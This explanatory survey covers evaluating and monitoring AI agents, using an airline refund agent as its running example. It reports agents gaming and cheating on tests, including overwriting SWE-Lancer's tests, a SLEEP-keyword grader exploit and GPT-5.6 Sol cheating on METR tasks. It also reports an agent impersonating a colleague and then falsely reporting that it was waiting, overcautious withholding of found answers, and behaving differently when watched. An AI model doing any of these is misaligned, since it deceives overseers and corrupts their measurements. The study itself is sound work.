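# Evaluating and monitoring AI agents: missing benchmarks, live or after-the-fact monitoring, and what counts as a human in the loop

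## Why agents are hard to test and to monitor

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools over several steps with limited human input. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind that answers questions in a chatbot, with software that turns the model's output into actions, such as a database search, an edit to a file or a payment. Evaluation means testing such a system to learn what it does and how well, mostly before release. Monitoring means measuring it after release. Engineers have decades of experience doing both with ordinary software, and a good deal with models that return one answer to one question, but much of that experience transfers poorly to agents.

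Experts do not agree on what counts as an agent. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of over 40 experts at the Brookings Institution in October 2025. Some definitions are based on tool use, some on the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and some require continual learning. The report recommends treating agency as a matter of degree and asking what a given system can do and how it can fail. Those questions are more useful for testing than whether the system counts as an agent, because testing gets harder as the number of steps and the reach of the tools grow.

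### The refund agent

Suppose an airline hands its customer-service chat to an agent that can look up bookings, read the refund policy, issue refunds and send messages. A customer writes that the airline cancelled her flight and asks for her 240 euros back. The model first outputs a request to look up her booking. Software outside the model runs the search and returns the record as text. The model then requests the policy, compares it with the booking, requests a refund of 240 euros and writes the customer a confirmation.

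Each of these requests is a tool call, which is a piece of output in a fixed format that names an operation and its arguments, here "issue refund", a booking number and an amount. The format is useful because the service that receives a call can authenticate the caller, check that the arguments have the right form and record the request, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) explains. But a well-formed call can still be the wrong one. For example, the payment system will accept a refund of 240 euros for the wrong customer.

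The scaffold, which some engineers call the harness, consists of the prompts, tools and feedback loops that turn a model into an agent. For the airline, it includes the instructions on tone and policy, the list of permitted tools, the code that returns their results to the model, and the rule that ends a conversation. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Zhu and Cai cite research on coding agents in which changing the commands and feedback available to the model altered performance, even though the model stayed the same. The airline therefore cannot infer its agent's reliability from its model's published scores.

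A trajectory is everything the agent read, reasoned, did and received in one run, and the log is the written record of it. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. The refund agent's last message may be "Your refund is on its way" when the payment database contains no refund, so whoever checks the agent has to look in the database.

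### What older tests take for granted

The traditional way to test a model is to give it an input and compare its output with an answer key. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how this made sense when the model was a static component and evaluators ran it on a fixed dataset and averaged the results into a figure such as accuracy. The airline could test its agent this way by writing 500 questions about the refund policy, attaching a correct answer to each and counting the matches. A score of 98% would show that the model can state the policy, but it would show little about what happens to customers' money.

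Agents take many steps, and a grade on the final output doesn't show where a run went wrong. If two passengers share a name and the agent opens the wrong booking at the start, it may carry out every later step correctly and still refund the wrong passenger. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the step where the error entered. In the larger of its two collections, with 88 runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on that evidence in only 7 of those 68. These figures need some caution because a language model did the annotation, no human has yet checked a sample, and the runs come from question-answering and programming tasks in sandboxes rather than from live services.

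Testing on a fixed dataset also assumes that the inputs stay the same. An agent's own actions determine much of what it reads next, so if two runs diverge at the second step, they face different problems at the third. The environment also changes independently of the agent. For example, a colleague in the call centre may already have issued the refund, or the airline may have revised its policy overnight. Tabassi and colleagues conclude that contained tests cannot fully characterise agents and call for trials in settings that resemble deployment.

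An agent's mistakes can also have side effects, such as paying out a wrong refund, and a grader that inspects only the requested result can miss what else the agent changed. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A test of whether the agent obtained the code would record the failure but not the altered account. Ordinary technical faults can cause side effects too. If a payment system issues a refund but its acknowledgement gets lost, an agent that simply tries again pays twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a grader) on which naive retries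 after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

An answer key works poorly for tasks that can be done correctly in several ways. The refund agent might check the customer's identity before or after it reads the policy, and it might offer a new flight that she prefers to the money. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on a customer-service benchmark because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer. The airline might not consider that result better, and the answer key cannot settle the question. But a grader that checked only the final state would be too loose, because it would pass an agent that never verified the customer's identity. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test combines several checks. The ticket must be resolved and the refund processed, the log must include an identity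 check and a refund of no more than 100 dollars, the conversation must end within ten turns, and a second model grades the tone and whether the answer was based on the policy the agent looked up.

An agent can handle a request correctly once and fail on the same request later, because a language model's output varies between runs. Testers therefore need repeated attempts to measure how often an agent succeeds at a task it can do. One measure of this reliability is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent attempts.

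### How errors compound

A short calculation shows why the number of steps matters so much. If a task needs N steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability of a run without any error is

p^N.

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting every step right is about 90% for 10 steps and about 37% for 100. It falls below 50% at step 69. Increasing the per-step chance to 99.9% raises the chance for 100 steps to about 90%. A per-step improvement that would barely show up on a test of single answers can therefore decide whether a long task is feasible.

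The calculation counts a run as successful only if it has no errors, which assumes that errors are never corrected. It also assumes that the steps are independent. Wang and colleagues present it only as a baseline, which is appropriate because both assumptions are often false for agents.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they can cluster. Suppose the refund agent does 100 runs of 100 steps each. In one run it opens the wrong booking at the start and gets every step wrong, and in the other 99 it makes no mistakes. Its 100 errors in 10,000 steps amount to 99% reliability per step, for which the formula predicts that 37% of runs will be clean, yet 99% are. Clustering can therefore make the formula overestimate how many runs go wrong, but the runs that do go wrong contain more errors. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) describe the mechanism in *Beyond pass@1*: "a confused agent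 tends to stay confused". Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment cited by Wang and colleagues, in which researchers planted wrong outputs in a model's history and found that its later accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues also cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. That gap is weaker evidence, because hard edits produce both the first failure and the next.

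An agent can lower its risk of failure by correcting errors, for example by rereading a record, noticing a mismatch and starting again. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never recovers from an error, about one run in ten has avoided failure after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, the share rises to about six in ten, with the same error rate. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them, but recovery lowers the risk of failure even if the exact values differ.

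*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that breaks a task into the smallest possible pieces, gives the model one piece at a time and corrects errors along the way. Without correction, an agent would need an error rate of one in a million per step to have even a 37% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. The result shows that long tasks need not fail. It is less clear how far this applies to customer service, because a conversation about a cancelled flight does not divide so neatly into small pieces that software can check.

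Correcting an error also requires someone or something to notice it. In one test that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers injected faults into the agents' tools. The agents flagged explicit error messages in 91% of trials, but plausible wrong values in 59%. The refund agent will probably react if the booking system times out. But if the system returns a fare of 420 euros when the customer paid 240, the agent may well refund 420, and a later review won't recover the money.

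A single per-step success rate predicts little about how an agent will do on a long task. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks, ranging from jobs that take a person under five minutes to jobs that take more than two hours, for a total of 23,392 runs. On software engineering, the average score, which included credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Because the kind of work mattered as well as its length, an airline that wants to know how well its agent handles thirty-step complaints has to test it on complaints of that length.

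### Why a healthy dashboard proves little

Since tests leave this much open, a natural response is to monitor the agent once it is in service, as software companies already do with other systems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, trace this practice to DevOps, which combines software development and operations. The industry was coalescing around it by 2008. DevOps teams automate their tests and track how the running service performs, with measures such as uptime (the share of time that it responds) and latency (how long a response takes). MLOps later extended automated monitoring to machine learning, where it typically checks for drift. A model trained on last year's data may do badly when this year's inputs look different, so engineers compare the two and investigate when they diverge. Firms have since proposed "LLMOps" and "AgentOps"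 for newer systems. Rao and colleagues judge that the tools inherited from DevOps and MLOps cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems require.

Monitoring the refund agent's service and inputs doesn't show whether a particular refund was right. Suppose the airline tightens its policy, the agent misreads the new wording, and in one week it pays 300 customers who weren't entitled to a refund. The chat stays up and replies within two seconds. Every tool call returns a success code, because the payment system did what the calls requested. The customers' messages resemble last month's, so the drift alarm doesn't go off, and satisfaction scores may even rise. The accounts department finds the loss at the end of the month. Conversely, if a storm grounded half the fleet, a flood of unusual messages would set off the drift alarm even if the agent handled each of them correctly.

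NIST AI 800-4 is the fullest public account of such gaps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026. Rao and colleagues, who wrote it, work or worked at NIST, most of them at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for NIST's AI Consortium. The attendance figures for the three add up to 216, although the document also gives a total of over 250. The team also reviewed 87 papers that either described real cases of monitoring or advanced methods for it. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. This produced six categories of monitoring, which the right-hand column below applies to the airline.

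| Category | Question | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do the right customers get the right amount? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do the chat, booking and payment systems respond? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do customers understand why the agent refused them? |
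| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Can someone talk the agent into refunding a stranger's ticket? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Does it respect passengers' legal rights? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do wrongful refusals fall mostly on one group of customers? |

Uptime and latency belong to the operational row, and drift alarms cover one part of functionality. The week of mistaken refunds is also a functionality problem, and Rao and colleagues report that such problems are hard to monitor because of a lack of ground truth, which a dashboard can't supply. A benchmark comes with a grader, but in live use the correct result for each case is often late, expensive or unavailable. The airline would have to pay someone to re-decide a sample of refunds to learn how many were wrong. Workshop participants also asked how to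 set a baseline for normal performance and how large a deviation should trigger a review.

Fragmented logging is the other gap that particularly affects agents. The record of a single refund may be split among the model's provider, the airline's chat software, the booking system and the payment processor, and someone has to combine these logs to reconstruct why the refund was made. When several agents work together, communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of all of them at one moment. Fuller logs also raise privacy concerns because they contain customers' personal data. Participants singled out long agentic tasks as expensive to monitor, and one paper in the review warns that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of what they monitor. Several sources raise the possibility that a system behaves differently when observed, which would undermine both testing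 and monitoring.

NIST AI 800-4 is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but weaker evidence of how much each difficulty matters. It counts statements rather than failures, so its proportions reflect who attended and which papers the team selected. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before much of the recent growth in agents.

People who accept all of these difficulties still disagree about where confidence in an agent should come from:

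- Advocates of better tests before release want realistic environments and repeated runs, because a mistake in a test harms no customer.
- Advocates of live monitoring want automated checks during a run that can flag, halt or escalate an action, because no test anticipates everything that users and environments will do.
- Advocates of retrospective monitoring want complete records and a systematic review of them after the actions have taken effect, because many errors become visible only across a whole trajectory or across many of them.
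- Advocates of a human in the loop want a person to decide before the agent does anything of consequence, although they differ over what that person must know and be able to do.

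## The case for better tests before release

An airline can find out whether its refund agent pays the wrong customers by putting the agent into service and waiting for complaints, or by running it on a copy of the booking system filled with invented passengers, where a wrong refund costs nothing. On the copy, the airline can send the same request a hundred times, restore the database after each run, and then give a competing agent exactly the same requests, which it can't do with real customers. Whoever writes the test cases also knows the right result for each one, information that Rao and colleagues found very hard to obtain in live monitoring.

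Testing agents before release can reveal serious faults cheaply. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times for about $40,000, less than two dollars a run. In the logs, they found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would have cost somebody money in live use.

Benchmarks also steer development because companies compete on published scores, so a quality that no benchmark covers tends to get less work. Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) write in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* that "what we measure shapes what we build." The same pressure can ruin a benchmark, because developers may raise the score without improving the agent, as Tabassi and colleagues warn. Researchers who work on better tests admit that many current ones are poor, but they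 believe the faults can be fixed and the missing tests can be written.

### How an agent benchmark works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in settings that include an airline's reservation desk. Each task gives the agent policy rules to follow and a customer with an identity, a history and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The original release has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's encyclopedia entry on the benchmark.

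The environment is a simulation containing a database of reservations and the tools for reading and changing it. A second language model plays the customer and answers the agent's questions. Every run has to start from the same clean state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a graphics-card programming benchmark, KernelBench, that left the correct answers in the card's memory, where agents could read them.

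A scaffold connects the model to this environment. Some benchmarks include one, and others leave the choice to the tester. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation harness" for the surrounding infrastructure that hosts the agent, tracks its calls to the model and handles the grading.

The tester also sets a budget, a limit on steps, time or money. The run ends when the agent stops or the budget runs out. The limit can change the result a good deal. Kirgis and colleagues cite work on cybersecurity agents whose performance kept rising as their use of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) grew by several orders of magnitude. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the budget is reported with it.

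Finally, a grader decides whether the run succeeded. In τ-bench, it compares the database at the end of the conversation with a goal state that annotators recorded in advance. Coding benchmarks usually run unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code behaves correctly. Other graders compare the agent's answer with a reference text or have another language model judge it.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

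Testers who repeat a task have to decide how to count the attempts. While pass^k requires all k attempts to succeed, pass@k is the probability that at least one of them does. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, independently on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds on 80% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of five succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2^5, or over 99.9%, while the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A programmer who can run five candidate fixes through a test suite and keep one that works may reasonably care about pass@5. An airline that uses an agent to issue refunds should look at pass^5, because it can't issue five refunds to a customer and keep only the correct one.

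Testers don't know p, but they can estimate pass^k from the results of n attempts. If c of those attempts succeeded, the estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for k = 5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 33%, but that method overestimates on average when the number of attempts is small.

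Benchmarks average these figures over many tasks, so they don't show how failures are distributed. *E-Bench* (2026) tests multi-step tool use in software products, with three attempts per task and credit only if the agent makes exactly the required changes. The best of 11 models, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.79% of attempts. It solved 87.62% of the tasks at least once and 58.82% all three times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 98% at least once and 40% all three times. The tasks therefore varied a lot in difficulty for Kimi-K3, which never solved about 12% of them and solved another 29% only some of the time. GPT-5.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks only some of the time.

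Tasks that an agent completes only some of the time are a problem for a company that wants to deploy it. The company can give a person any task the agent always fails, but a task the agent completes two times out of three may look safe after a single trial.

However, repeating a test under identical conditions measures only consistency. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) extends τ-bench's approach by varying the conditions and injecting faults, because an agent can handle a request reliably in a simulation where nothing goes wrong and still fail when a tool breaks.

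### Repairing the tests

Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark must meet two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. A refund test would lack task validity if the agent could find the answers in a file, and it would lack outcome validity if the grader accepted the agent's claim to have made the payment without checking it.

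Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from their own experience and a study of 17 widely used benchmarks. Under the checklist, developers should, for example, keep agents away from the correct answers, write an automatic solver to show that each task is possible, and investigate when agents fail easy tasks but pass hard ones. A grader that compares database states should accept every state that a correct solution can produce, and also check records that the agent had no reason to touch. The team then scored ten popular benchmarks against the list, including τ-bench and SWE-bench. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

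Some of the errors were large. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a file system that the agent could write to. Without knowing the password, an agent could overwrite the tests with a statement that is always true and score 100% without doing any work. Errors can also lower scores. In the web-browser part of OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because real websites had changed since its release, which cut one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points.

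The checklist also helped fix CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites through known vulnerabilities. One such attack makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is correct, so the delay reveals the answer. The grader looked for the command SLEEP in the database log, so agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw had inflated performance by 32.5%. They also became suspicious when agents passed one kind of attack every time. They found that the agents could reach the target server directly over the internal network, and success rates fell by 10% when they closed that route.

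These results support the view that benchmarks can be fixed, since simple exploits and a reading of the code exposed most of the flaws. They are weaker evidence of how wrong published scores have been. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer by cheating, but Zhu and colleagues don't claim that the agents on its leaderboard cheated.

Other developers have begun to use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, applies it item by item. After a pilot study exposed shortcuts, the developers closed them. A separate agent now computes each score on data that the tested agent never sees, and another agent, which the developers validated against human judgment, inspects every trajectory for attempts to game the test. The developers say the main remaining gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

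Results from even a sound test can't be compared if every laboratory runs it differently. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of the nine benchmarks they chose had ever been run with the same scaffold on four or more of the models they studied. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard provides a shared harness that accepts any agent with a simple programming interface, spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines and records the cost of each run. The harness cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

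They used it to run nine models on benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The models date from 2025 or before and newer ones perform better, but the comparisons between set-ups are still useful. On one web-navigation benchmark, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 to run and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. On eight of the nine benchmarks, at least one cheaper run was as accurate as the most expensive one or more so. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy. A company that looked only at a ranking by accuracy would miss these findings.

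During the project, some providers replaced the model behind an unchanged name without notice, so two testers who follow the same procedure a month apart may be testing different models. A scaffold in τ-bench's official repository also included examples from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this in the logs after paying for the runs and had to discard the results.

Zhu and colleagues recommend releasing a benchmark's tasks and grading software, which lets outsiders find flaws. But Tabassi and colleagues point out that public tasks can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. They recommend holding back some test environments that differ meaningfully from the training conditions. Developers can do both by publishing one set of tasks for inspection and keeping another private for the scores that count, although outsiders then cannot check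 the quality of the private set. Neither set helps if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better for that reason.

### METR's time horizon, a suite outgrown

Even a well-built benchmark stops being useful when agents become too good for it. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

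To obtain the human times, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives the agent six independent runs at each task. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a passing grade by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

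P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, P(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. An agent typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The time horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its own time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

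A 50% success rate is also far below what most businesses need. If β were 1, a value used here only for illustration, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Finding the point where success falls to one half requires enough tasks that the agent fails, and by 2026 the suite was running out of them. The news site The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Statistical choices also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling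 mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks.

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different estimates because the model cheated on some tasks. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but this removed the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. METR said it considers none of the three estimates robust.

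METR has since extended the suite and published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that the trend continued after the harder tasks were added.

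The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. In one such task, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. This evidence suggests that people still have to write the missing benchmarks.

METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR tested six models on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per run, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. A graded measure can't saturate the way a fixed list of tasks does, because there is usually further improvement to find. But the estimate of what human researchers cost, about $2,500 for each 1% gain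 in speed, relies on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates, and METR calls it very uncertain.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He bases part of his argument on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. Software can score all of the tasks, none involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. The time horizon can still be useful for comparing models on well-specified software work, but these differences mean that an airline can learn little from it about an agent that deals with customers and pays out money.

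### What still lacks an accepted test

Meimandi and colleagues screened 138 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and reviewed 84 of them to see what agent evaluations measure. Of the 84, 83% used technical measures such as success rate or speed, 53% covered safety and governance, 30% covered economic effects, and 30% used human-centred measures such as trust and usability. Only 15% combined technical and human-centred measures, and 5% followed a system over time.

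The proportions are rough. Companies keep many of their evaluations private, and the breakdown by origin doesn't fit the totals. Human-centred measures were used in 57% of industry papers and 34% of academic ones, but in only 30% of papers overall, which is impossible unless many papers belonged to neither group. Technical measures still predominate by too wide a margin for such errors to change the result. This pattern is also consistent with which abilities lack an accepted benchmark.

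Tasks that last for days are one gap in current tests, despite METR's new suite. A task that takes a person a week may take an agent only hours, so success at it doesn't show how the agent behaves when it runs for a week. Over a week, its surroundings change and the effects of its earlier actions accumulate. Tabassi and colleagues say that methods for testing this drift are largely unexplored.

Memory across sessions makes a single score less meaningful. If the refund agent remembers each passenger's history, it may treat two passengers with the same request differently, and a tester must check whether it treats some passengers worse. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating all persistence as one thing. An agent may carry over a past conversation, an unfinished task, a learned skill or a permission. A test of whether it recalls last month's conversation would not reveal whether it still acts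 on an exception a manager granted for one case.

τ²-bench, a 2025 successor to τ-bench, is a partial attempt to test work among several agents. In its telecom tasks, both the agent and the simulated customer can operate tools, so the agent has to coordinate with someone who also changes things. The maintainers released a further version, τ³-bench, in March 2026. A conversation between one agent and one customer still leaves out networks of agents with competing goals, where problems may come from how the agents interact. Zhu and Cai also point out that when researchers gave single agents the same computing budget as teams of agents, some of the teams' reported advantage came into question, so a fair benchmark has to hold the budget constant.

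It is hard to tell from results alone whether an agent stayed within its authorised scope. The refund agent might reach the right final state by using an administrator's account without permission. Zhu and Cai observe that a tool call that matches the reference answer may still be unauthorised. τ-bench's policy rules cover part of the problem, and the checklist's advice to examine records outside the task covers another part. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had violated an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks on two benchmarks, but they counted violations in the final answer, which are much less serious than exceeding authority.

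Tests of whether agents can undo mistakes mostly examine whether they can carry on after something goes wrong, as the faults in *ReliabilityBench* do. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents which corrected an error during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, although easier tasks may explain some of that difference. Neither result covers damage that has already occurred outside the system. A test of that would start the refund agent after a wrong payment and grade whether it notices, tells someone and gets the money back. Zhu and Cai note that when researchers evaluate recovery at all, they often do so in settings they can simply reset.

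When an agent should ask a question depends on how heavily a benchmark penalizes questions and mistakes. Suppose a wrong refund costs the airline 240 euros, and a question that would prevent it costs 5 euros in time and annoyance. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds about 2%. Many benchmarks don't set such penalties. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details, so always guessing maximizes an agent's expected score. Telling agents not to guess can make them too cautious. AssistantBench includes such an instruction, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld answers on it even when it had found the right information.

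The quality of human oversight may be the hardest thing to benchmark. Meimandi and colleagues single out TrAAIT, a validated survey of how far clinicians trust an AI system, as a good human-centred instrument. But it measures trust, and a clinician can trust a system that is wrong. Tabassi and colleagues want evaluations to cover the interfaces and alerts through which people supervise fast agents, but they consider current simulations of human behaviour poor substitutes for real people. Testers would therefore have to recruit overseers, plant errors, and bring in fresh participants whenever the agent or its interface changes. Such a test costs far more than two dollars a run, and participants would remember earlier attempts.

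## The case for watching agents as they act

The airline can use tests with invented passengers to measure how often its agent refunds the wrong person, but those tests can't stop a wrong refund to a real passenger. Advocates of live monitoring want software that can stop such refunds. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025 by Partnership on AI, sets out their argument. It was written by thirteen people from universities, civil society and companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, the kinds of groups that the Partnership, a nonprofit, brings together.

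The case for live monitoring is based on the difference between giving answers and taking actions. A chatbot that misstates a refund policy gives a customer bad information, which she can check or ignore, but an agent that misreads the policy pays out money. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls the chatbot's failure informational and the agent's operational. Partnership on AI accepts that design and context affect when an agent fails, but holds that the agent's actions directly cause the harm. Preventing that harm therefore requires detecting the failure before or during the action.

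The report defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the run or escalates to a person. A screen that only lists refunds as they go out would not qualify, because it doesn't flag or stop suspicious ones.

Real incidents give the argument some support. In 152 of the 695 cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In others, the agent completed a consequential action faster than anyone could reasonably react. But a collection of incidents can't show how often agents fail in these ways, because errors that somebody caught in time are less likely to be included.

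### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

Monitoring can cost about as much as the agent itself, so Partnership on AI bases how robust it should be on three factors. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct or undo an action. Affordances are what the agent's architecture lets it do, such as choosing and chaining tools by itself or keeping memories across sessions. The table applies these factors to three of the refund agent's actions.

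| Action | Stakes | Reversibility | Affordance that would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a booking | High, if the record holds personal and payment data | Nothing to undo in the database | Memory that carries the record into another customer's chat |
| Refund 240 euros | Modest for one payment, high for hundreds | Poor once the money has arrived | Freedom to choose among payment tools |
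| Send a confirmation | Low, unless the text makes a legal promise | None once the customer has read it | Freedom to choose recipients |

The factors can conflict. Looking up a booking changes nothing, but the report counts access to sensitive personal data as high-stakes. A confirmation is usually harmless, but a sentence promising compensation might bind the airline.

The report lists financial transactions as irreversible, which is a cautious but coarse default. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if the earlier state was recorded, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. It is compensable if a known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost. A refund that the airline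 can still cancel at the bank would probably be compensable, but it becomes hard to recover once the money is in a stranger's account, because recovery then depends on the stranger.

An undo command isn't a complete solution either. In experiments with text files, Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy after an agent's edit. This brought back the original text, but whenever a colleague had made later changes, it erased those too.

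Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should never take an irreversible action on its own, and they count any deliberate message to an outsider as irreversible. Under that rule, the refund agent would need a person's approval before telling a customer that her refund is on its way. Few airlines would accept this, and Waghmare and Sufi say that classifying actions by reversibility doesn't replace judging their severity. The classes are also hard to assign. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's proposals, and only 75 of the ratings matched the draft registry that accompanies the scheme.

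### When a check happens and what follows

Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across steps, because no single check catches everything. Before an action, the scaffold can hold the proposed tool call and forward it only if it passes the check. For a refund, the check might compare the amount with the fare in the booking before the call reaches the payment system. Checking first can prevent the whole loss from a wrong refund, but it delays every call.

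Checks during execution are useful for actions that take time or happen in parts. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, describes runtime monitors that track the flow of information and changes in state. Suppose an agent starts refunding all 300 passengers on a cancelled flight. Such a monitor could stop the batch after twelve payments if it found that some passengers had already accepted another flight.

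Checks across steps cover the order of calls and how they add up, since each call may look fine alone. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a language for writing such rules. It includes terms such as Before and After, so an operator can require authentication before a sensitive call. The airline could use it to forbid refunds before an identity check. A similar rule could flag the third refund to one card within an hour.

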